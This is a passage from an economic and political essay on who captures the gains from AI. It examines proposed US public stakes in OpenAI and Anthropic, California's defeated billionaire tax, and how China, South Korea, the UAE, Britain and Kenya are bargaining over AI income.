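A family of four would get about $80 a year from the smaller stake and $800 from the larger one. Alaska's 2026 dividend was $1,200 per person. The exact valuation makes little difference. A week before Anthropic's sale closed, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the company at about $1.2 trillion, which would lower the smaller stake's annual payment from $20 to $18 per person.

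The table includes the last row because the fund could not sell shares and would depend on dividends. Fortune reported that large technology companies on the Nasdaq 100 index trade at about 34 times their yearly profits, so their profits are about 2.9% of their value. Even if both AI companies earned that much and paid it all out, they could not pay 5%. They earn far less now. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and in June Anthropic was only approaching its first profitable quarter. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he did not expect normal dividends for a very long time.

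Sanders gives a much higher figure, about $1,000 per person in the first years. Paying that to everyone would cost $342 billion a year. At a 5% payout, the fund would need to hold about $6.8 trillion, close to the $7 trillion that his office thinks it could eventually reach. The taxed businesses would have to be worth almost $14 trillion, five times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Including the AI businesses of Google, Microsoft, Meta and others might bring the total to that level, depending on how officials separate those businesses from the rest of each company and what investors would pay for shares after the government had taken half.

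American output is roughly $90,000 per person, so each percentage point that workers lose from their share of national income is worth about $900 a year per resident. $20 would make up about 2% of a one-point loss, and $200 would make up less than a quarter. OpenAI's offer would therefore barely share the gains in the weak sense, and would not come close to sharing them in the strong sense if AI kept lowering the labour share.

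The argument for owning shares anyway is that they pay more if AI companies become far more valuable. If the two companies grew tenfold in value, the 5% stake would pay $200 per person and the 50% stake $2,000. But the shares protect the public only if the gains from AI go to companies in the fund. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, most of the gains eventually go to the owners of hardware, so a fund that held AI developers but no chip makers or data centres could miss much of them.

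### California's billionaires

The only offer that voters could accept or reject themselves in 2026 was California's Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mainly to pay for health care. SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union of hospital and clinic workers, backed the measure and estimated that it would raise $100 billion. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it and tried to keep it off the ballot. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but the two sides could not agree.

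The measure lost by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, a countermeasure that billionaires had put on the ballot and that bans future state taxes on financial assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes it as a new obstacle to any wealth tax. Only another popular vote can override it, not the legislature. Alaskans never got this kind of protection for their dividend. The union says it will try again in 2028, but it would have to get around or repeal Proposition 42.

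Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one. Their $378 million was a lot for a state campaign but less than 0.4% of the $100 billion at stake, so for the billionaires it was worth spending if it lowered the chance of the tax by even 0.4 percentage points. Money cannot explain the whole result, since Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood of California also opposed the tax. Some voters may have believed the warning that billionaires would leave and take their income tax with them, a reasonable worry in a state that depends heavily on a few rich taxpayers.

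Taxes on high incomes did much better. California voters extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted a graduated income tax with a top rate of 8.4%, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also passed new taxes on million-dollar incomes. Opponents spent far less against the measures in Washington and Colorado.

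Khan's argument about targeted taxes fits this pattern well. California has a couple of hundred billionaires, and a levy on them alone united some of the richest people in the country against it, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Income taxes apply to many more people, each of whom has less to lose. But they would reach little of the wealth that AI creates, because founders have no income from the rising value of their shares unless they sell. So far American voters have been willing to tax the income of the rich, but the richest owners have blocked taxes on their wealth.

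### Are the offers concessions to the public?

On one reading, AI owners are offering to share because they are afraid of the public. Amodei put this fear most plainly when he warned of a tax "designed by a mob." Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI developers, and that he had been telling other chief executives so for six months. Newsom said the pitchforks were already here, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. The OpenAI Foundation set aside $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption.

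In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 10% were more excited than concerned. Trump's supporters were uneasy too. His former strategist Steve Bannon repeatedly attacked AI companies on his show, and Republican lawmakers pushed for limits on the industry that the White House kept rejecting.

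People who worry about AI don't necessarily want shares in it. In the survey that Dynan and colleagues report, a guaranteed public job was more popular than a monthly payment, and a fund that paid $20 a year would meet neither demand. If fear were the main motive, companies should also have offered more as the pressure rose, but the reported offer after Sanders's proposal was 5%, the top of the range that people in the industry had already been discussing.

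The other reading is that the offer is a pact between companies and officials that would harm the public through lighter regulation. Zuckerman suggests that a fund may insure AI companies against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win the administration's favour. The news came days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while officials were still deciding when the company could release it widely. With a 5% stake, the government would lose money whenever it delayed a model.

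Precedents make a pact easy to imagine. In 2025 U.S. Steel gave the White House a golden share, which lets the government veto some business decisions, to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, warned that a government with a stake might be "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" (Quartz, 2026). Ownership does not have to weaken regulation, though, since Norway has owned most of its largest oil company for decades and still regulates the industry firmly. But Norway's parliament set the terms, and its government also invests its oil savings in companies abroad, which it does not regulate.

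Most Americans seem to oppose the trade that such a pact would involve. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The survey did not offer a payment for accepting fewer rules, and a large enough one might change some minds.

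Timing is the best evidence for the pact. Altman began pitching the stake in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders's proposal, and he took it to the administration before he took it to the public. He may simply believe in the idea, since he supported a universal basic income for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* lists goodwill and government contracts as other possible motives. The evidence against the pact is that the other companies did not join. The government did far more harm to Anthropic than to OpenAI, yet as far as anyone has reported, Anthropic did not offer shares in exchange for better treatment.

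Both readings may be partly right, one for Trump and the other for Altman. Trump seems to be responding to the public, because he wants voters to like AI and his own supporters don't. Altman's offer looks more like an attempt to win good relations with the officials who control when OpenAI can sell its models. A deal could satisfy both men while giving households almost nothing, as long as the fund sounded large. The public's main protection is that such a deal would probably need approval from Congress, where opponents on the left would want more and many on the right would want none.

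The events of November probably reduced the owners' fear of voters, at least over their wealth, though income taxes passed and the union will try again. OpenAI probably needs political support in Washington more than it did before. It has lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors, and Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks it is caught in a "down-round trap", in which a company struggles to raise money without accepting a lower price for its shares. Anthropic now has about $119.5 billion in new money, before expenses, and can resist handing over shares for longer. If a developer does hand over shares in the next year or two, it will more likely be one that needs the government's help, and the public would then own part of the company with the weaker prospects.

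## The bargain over AI in other countries

OpenAI could offer Washington a stake because it is an American company and needs Washington's permission to sell its models. Few other governments are in that position. China has leading developers of its own, South Korea makes the memory chips that developers everywhere need, and Abu Dhabi has bought shares in American AI companies. Britain and Kenya mostly buy AI from companies whose owners live abroad. The table shows what we would expect in each country, based on the earlier cases.

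| Country | Who owns the AI income | Whom rulers have to satisfy | What the earlier cases predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Founders and investors, whom the party can overrule | Party, army, city dwellers who expect jobs | Protection of jobs, small transfers |
| South Korea | Shareholders of two chip makers, roughly half of them foreign | Voters, unions, large companies | Good deals for workers who can stop production, less for others |
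| United Arab Emirates | State funds and the ruling family | Ruling families and about a million citizens | Generous benefits for citizens, none for foreigners |
| United Kingdom | Mostly American shareholders | Voters, foreign investors, the US government | Small taxes on AI, with existing public services doing most of the sharing |
| Kenya | Foreign companies | Regional leaders, young protesters | Quick, visible benefits that may not last |

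### China: discipline without much sharing

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Ma's payments company, which would have raised at least $34 billion. The competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) the following April. In July 2021 the government barred companies that tutored schoolchildren from making a profit, which destroyed most of the tutoring industry within weeks.

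In August 2021 China's leader, Xi Jinping, made it a priority to narrow the gap between rich and poor, a goal the party calls "common prosperity". Alibaba and the games and messaging company Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for it. Together the pledges came to about $22 for each of China's 1.4 billion people, and the companies largely chose the projects themselves. Delivery riders gained something more definite, because regulators told the platforms to pay them at least the local minimum wage.

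The party was much more careful with the kind of wealth that many officials and urban families hold. It announced a property tax trial in October 2021 and postponed it five months later. Xi also warned that generous welfare would make people lazy. The campaign's main effect was to end the independence of a few very rich people, so it looks more like Velasco's attack on Peru's landowners than an attempt to raise ordinary incomes.

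The crackdown also contributed to Alibaba's shares losing about three-quarters of their value in two years, along with the slowing economy and American threats to expel Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with other founders, including Liang Wenfeng of the AI developer DeepSeek. A law protecting private business followed in May. The Chinese government seems to need the owners of AI companies more than it needed online retailers in 2021, because it is competing with the United States over AI.

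The party still says it aims for sharing in the strong sense. In its October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan, it called for household income to grow in step with the economy and pay in step with productivity. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, tells officials to assess the risk to jobs and favour uses that create them. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker it had replaced with AI.

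These measures protect people through their jobs, which fits the threat that unemployment poses to the party. About 12 million students graduate each year, and youth unemployment passed 21% in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months. Direct transfers are small. For example, a subsidy introduced in 2025 pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three.

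Chinese workers cannot form independent unions or vote the party out, so they have no organised way to punish it for missing its income target. The state owns stakes in some technology companies, such as 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which came with a board seat. Those stakes give officials influence over the companies but bring the public almost no money.

### South Korea: half a million dollars for chip workers

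South Korea's AI income comes mainly from Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for the servers that run AI models. Workers at the two companies can stop production, and in 2026 they used that power more successfully than any other group of workers has during the AI boom.

In 2025 SK hynix agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses every year for ten years. The company expects an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). The bonus pool would then be 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won (over $500,000) for each of roughly 35,000 employees.

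Samsung's unions demanded 20% of operating profit, and in March 93.1% of the members who voted authorised a general strike (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*). Choi Seung-ho, the leader of the biggest union, told a rally in April that an 18-day strike would cost the company 18 trillion won in operating profit. The two sides settled on May 20, the day before the strike was due to start, and 80% of the voting members approved the deal. Choi later denied to parliament that the union had bargained on the premise of a strike (권, 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장*), but with a trillion won a day at stake, Samsung would hardly have needed the union to state the threat.

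The settlement gave some memory-chip workers bonuses worth more than $400,000, paid in shares. Workers who make Samsung's phones, televisions and appliances got 6 million won each, about a hundredth as much. An opposition lawmaker said in parliament that the chip division had lost about 15 trillion won in 2023 and suggested that the device division's profits had kept it going. The device workers could therefore argue that they had helped pay for the chips that earned their colleagues these bonuses. Their union now demands the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares per employee, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026).

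The deal also divided the workers. Choi's union reportedly lost its majority status within weeks as its membership fell sharply (Fan 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). By mid-November workers were setting up a sixth and a seventh union at the company. South Korea's unions, unlike Sweden's, bargain mainly company by company, so a worker's share of the gains depends on whether their company, and even their division, is booming.

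### Promises and limits

SK hynix changed its ten-year bonus promise after one year. It had agreed to pay the bonuses in cash, but in August 2026 it proposed paying 60% in shares. Production workers voted that down, then three weeks later accepted half in shares, with 57% in favour (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). Opponents of the deal formed a new union. Shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to operating profit need their approval. The workers kept their 10% of operating profit, and the company says the scheme will run until 2034, but they have now seen that its terms can be revised in any year.

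Other unions wanted the same arrangement. Workers at Hyundai Motor staged a three-day partial strike in July for up to 30% of profit, and staff at Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging service, went on strike in June for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Hyundai's union also declared that no robot could enter a factory without its agreement.

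In September the labour ministry issued guidelines limiting both kinds of demand. Employers do not have to bargain over bonuses fixed as a percentage of profit, or over the decision to bring in robots or AI (Lim 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*). The vice-minister's reason was that shareholders and creditors also have legal claims on operating profit. Unions may bargain over job cuts caused by AI once a company has concrete plans for them. The guidelines do not undo existing agreements, so the chip workers keep theirs, but workers who came later have a weaker case (박 2026, *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만*). The guidelines do not bind the courts, and both unions and employers have objected to them.

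The minister responsible, Kim Young-hoon, is a former labour activist in a government that won office with union support. Kim said that demands for a set share of profit could deter foreign investors. Like General Motors in 1950 and Swedish employers in 1938, South Korean companies may have to pay more but would keep the right to decide which jobs machines do. That right matters more to unions now than it did in 1950 because they face humanoid robots, and this time the state set the terms.

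### South Korea's chip fund and the proposed dividend

Most South Koreans don't work for a chip maker. According to *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026), household income in the third quarter of 2026 rose 0.8% from a year earlier but fell 2.1% after inflation. Employment among young people has fallen for 49 months in a row. The decline began in late 2022, before the AI boom, and the number of young people is also shrinking, so AI is at most part of the cause. But the average household was not sharing the gains, even in the weak sense, during one of the largest export booms in the country's history.

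In August, South Korea's government proposed a public fund that would save tax revenue above a benchmark based on its average growth over the past decade, and spend it on AI, regional development and help for young people with jobs and housing. Money saved in good years could also cover shortfalls in bad ones (Business Standard, *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment*, 2026). The opposition People Power Party wanted to repay government debt instead. On December 2, the two main parties reached a deal that created the Future Fund, cut the share of its spending that officials can adjust without parliament from 30% to 20%, and allowed the fund to redeem government bonds.

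Parliament passed the budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. According to 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*, a smaller party complained that the floor leaders of the two big parties had settled it behind closed doors. This was an elite bargain, but between parties that both have to stand for election.

The fund should start with 201.5 trillion won (The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026)), or about $150 billion. That is around $2,900 per South Korean, while a 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth roughly $400 per American. South Korea raised the money without a new tax or donated shares, because its ordinary taxes already apply to the chip makers' profits. The South Korean case fits Khan's argument about general taxes better than any American case does.

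Households have no individual claim on the money, so Kim Min-seok, who leads the governing Democratic Party, has suggested a national dividend, or "K-Bonus". Some analysts think the fund could spare 7.8 trillion won for it, about 150,000 won ($114) per person. Rhie Sang-min, a researcher at the Fiscal Reform Institute, points out that officials may use their 20% discretion only on existing programmes. A dividend would need a supplementary budget and a vote in parliament.

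| Arrangement | Total | People covered | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix bonuses for 2026 | 25 trillion won | About 35,000 | About 700 million won |
| Future Fund spending planned for 2027 | 39 trillion won | About 52 million | About 750,000 won, in programmes |
| Proposed K-Bonus | 7.8 trillion won | About 52 million | About 150,000 won |

SK hynix's bonus pool is more than three times as large as the proposed dividend. For a typical household of two or three people, the dividend would roughly offset a single quarter's fall in real income. The opposition calls it an attempt to buy votes and says it would raise inflation just as the central bank is raising interest rates. At around 0.3% of national output, the dividend is probably too small to win many votes or add much to inflation.

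South Korea's government has thus discouraged sharing inside companies while creating a way to share nationally, which could reach far more people. Whether it does will depend on how much of the fund goes to households rather than back into the chip and AI industries. Jung (2026) reports in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* that President Lee Jae Myung and several ministers have called for a debate on narrowing the pay gap between large and small companies. They have not yet agreed on how to do it.

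### The Emirates: a state that owns the shares

Abu Dhabi already has the kind of stake in AI companies that Altman and Sanders proposed for Americans. Its state-backed investment company MGX, founded in 2024, holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, chairs MGX.

Such holdings are worth a lot per person in a country with few citizens. MGX does not publish the size of its stakes, but a 1% stake in each of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $27.5 billion in total. That is about $27,500 for each of the roughly one million Emirati citizens. It would be about $1,400 each for Saudi Arabia's roughly 20 million citizens, and about $80 each for everyone in the United States.

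No Emirati has a legal claim to the gains from AI. The country's national council can advise the rulers but not overrule them, and citizens get their share as they do with oil, largely through government jobs. This arrangement is vulnerable because much of the work is office work that AI does well. The rulers could keep paying people to do it anyway, and since the early 2020s they have also required larger private companies to hire more Emiratis each year. But such benefits can shrink, as they did in Saudi Arabia, which introduced a sales tax in 2018, tripled it to 15% in 2020 when oil revenue collapsed, and cancelled an allowance for public employees.

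In the Gulf, foreigners would bear most of the risk. An Indian accountant or Egyptian call-centre manager who loses a job to AI generally has to find another within months or leave the country. A Gulf state could therefore automate a large part of its economy without much visible unemployment, because many of the workers who lost their jobs would leave. This is the clearest case of the Gulf's division between insiders and outsiders carrying over from oil to AI.

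The rulers also have to satisfy Washington, because the chips they want are American. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres. The United States approved large chip exports that November. Unlike oil, AI has so far not given the Emirates an income that nobody abroad could easily cut off.

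### Britain and the problem of owners abroad

Britain had a leading AI company of its own until Google bought London-based DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's British researchers still pay income tax in Britain, but any rise in the company's value goes to the shareholders of its American parent.

A government in this position cannot tax most of the owners' gains, and foreign companies can often book their profits in another country. Britain has therefore, since 2020, taxed 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. This digital services tax raises about £800 million a year, or £12 per person. Google and Amazon responded by raising their charges to British advertisers and sellers, so British businesses pay part of the tax. The tax covers AI only when it is part of those services.

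The United States treats digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. Canada planned a 3% tax with the first payments due on June 30, 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on June 27, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept their taxes. Britain kept its tax, but in December the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain, partly out of frustration over the tax and food standards.

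The two sides have very different holding power. Britain sells the United States close to £60 billion of goods a year. An extra 10% tariff on them would cost up to £6 billion, more than seven times what the digital tax raises, though American buyers would pay some of that. A British government would risk this only if it valued the tax for more than its revenue.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, would bargain with scarce assets instead. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help create private value. The scarcest of these assets is electricity. Britain has at least 500 data centres, and another 315 projects have applied to connect to the grid, though some applications may be speculative. Even companies as large as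 Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A developer might well give up some equity to connect five years sooner.

Byrne says he worries that Britons will resist AI and slow its spread. In a May poll by King's College London, 65% of respondents expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected society to share them fairly. Trump gave a similar reason for offering Americans a stake, but Byrne would ask for payment in return for something the state supplies. The fund is still a proposal by one member of parliament.

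The state's leverage over sites is limited because a company can build in Norway or France instead. Britain can ask for little more than the value of its advantage over those countries. Once a data centre exists, the government can raise taxes on it more easily, because the company cannot move the building. But the chips inside need replacing every few years, and the company can put the replacements elsewhere. A stake in British data centres would at least be a stake in hardware, where Growiec and colleagues expect the income to end up.

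Using AI probably matters more to Britain than owning it. Byrne cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. After ten years, output would be roughly 1% to 5% higher, worth about £30 billion to £150 billion a year at today's prices. Britain's ordinary taxes on wages, profits and spending take more than a third of national output, and nobody in Washington objects to them. A 1% gain would therefore bring in about £10 billion, twelve times what the digital tax raises. This assumes the added income stays in Britain, which it would not if AI companies raised their prices enough to capture it.

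A country can also buy shares in foreign companies that own AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed companies on average, so Norwegians gain when American technology shares rise. Norway paid for its shares with oil savings. Britain, whose public debt is close to a year's national output, would have to borrow, and taxpayers would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

### Kenya: sites, workers and data

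Kenya has no large AI owner, and its income per head is around $2,000 a year. AI companies may want its geothermal power, English-speaking workers, data and more than 50 million potential customers.

Electricity is the most valuable thing to offer, but there is little to spare. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a data centre that would run on geothermal energy. The plan was to start at 100 megawatts and eventually reach a gigawatt, about two-fifths of Kenya's peak electricity demand of about 2.4 gigawatts. The project reportedly stalled when the companies wanted the government to guarantee payment for part of the capacity, which would have meant Kenya paying to host them instead of charging them.

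A contractor paid workers in Nairobi less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI's AI systems, *Time* reported in 2023. About 185 people who had moderated Facebook posts for the same contractor lost their jobs that year and sued. In 2024 a Kenyan appeals court ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, could face trial in Kenya. President William Ruto then promised outsourcing companies a law to protect them from such cases, and Meta's contractors later hired moderators in Ghana. The workers were necessary but easy to replace, as South Africa's miners were when companies could recruit across the region, so the ruling gave them little power over pay.

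Kenya's data may prove a better asset, because no other country can supply it. In December 2025 the government signed a health agreement with the United States that included sharing health data in return for aid. The High Court suspended the data sharing within days, after a consumer group and others objected. The courts' power to block a deal gives the public some say in its terms, but it also makes Kenya a slower partner than a neighbour with weaker courts.

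Kenya now taxes foreign digital companies at about 3% of what they earn there, which brings in little. If they earned $1 billion a year, the tax would raise $30 million, or about 50 cents per Kenyan. Taxing Kenyans more is dangerous for the government. In June 2024 young protesters, who had organised largely online, stormed parliament over a bill that would have raised taxes, and President William Ruto withdrew it after police had killed dozens of people.

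Kenya's rulers thus have good reason to fear the public, but the public cannot put the same pressure on the people who own the AI. Protests can stop the government from taking more from households, but they cannot make it collect much from companies that could serve Kenyan customers from another country. Neighbouring governments would have more leverage if they agreed on a common tax and common terms for data, because a company could not then play them off against one another. South Korea's chip makers, by comparison, had to settle because they could not move their factories.
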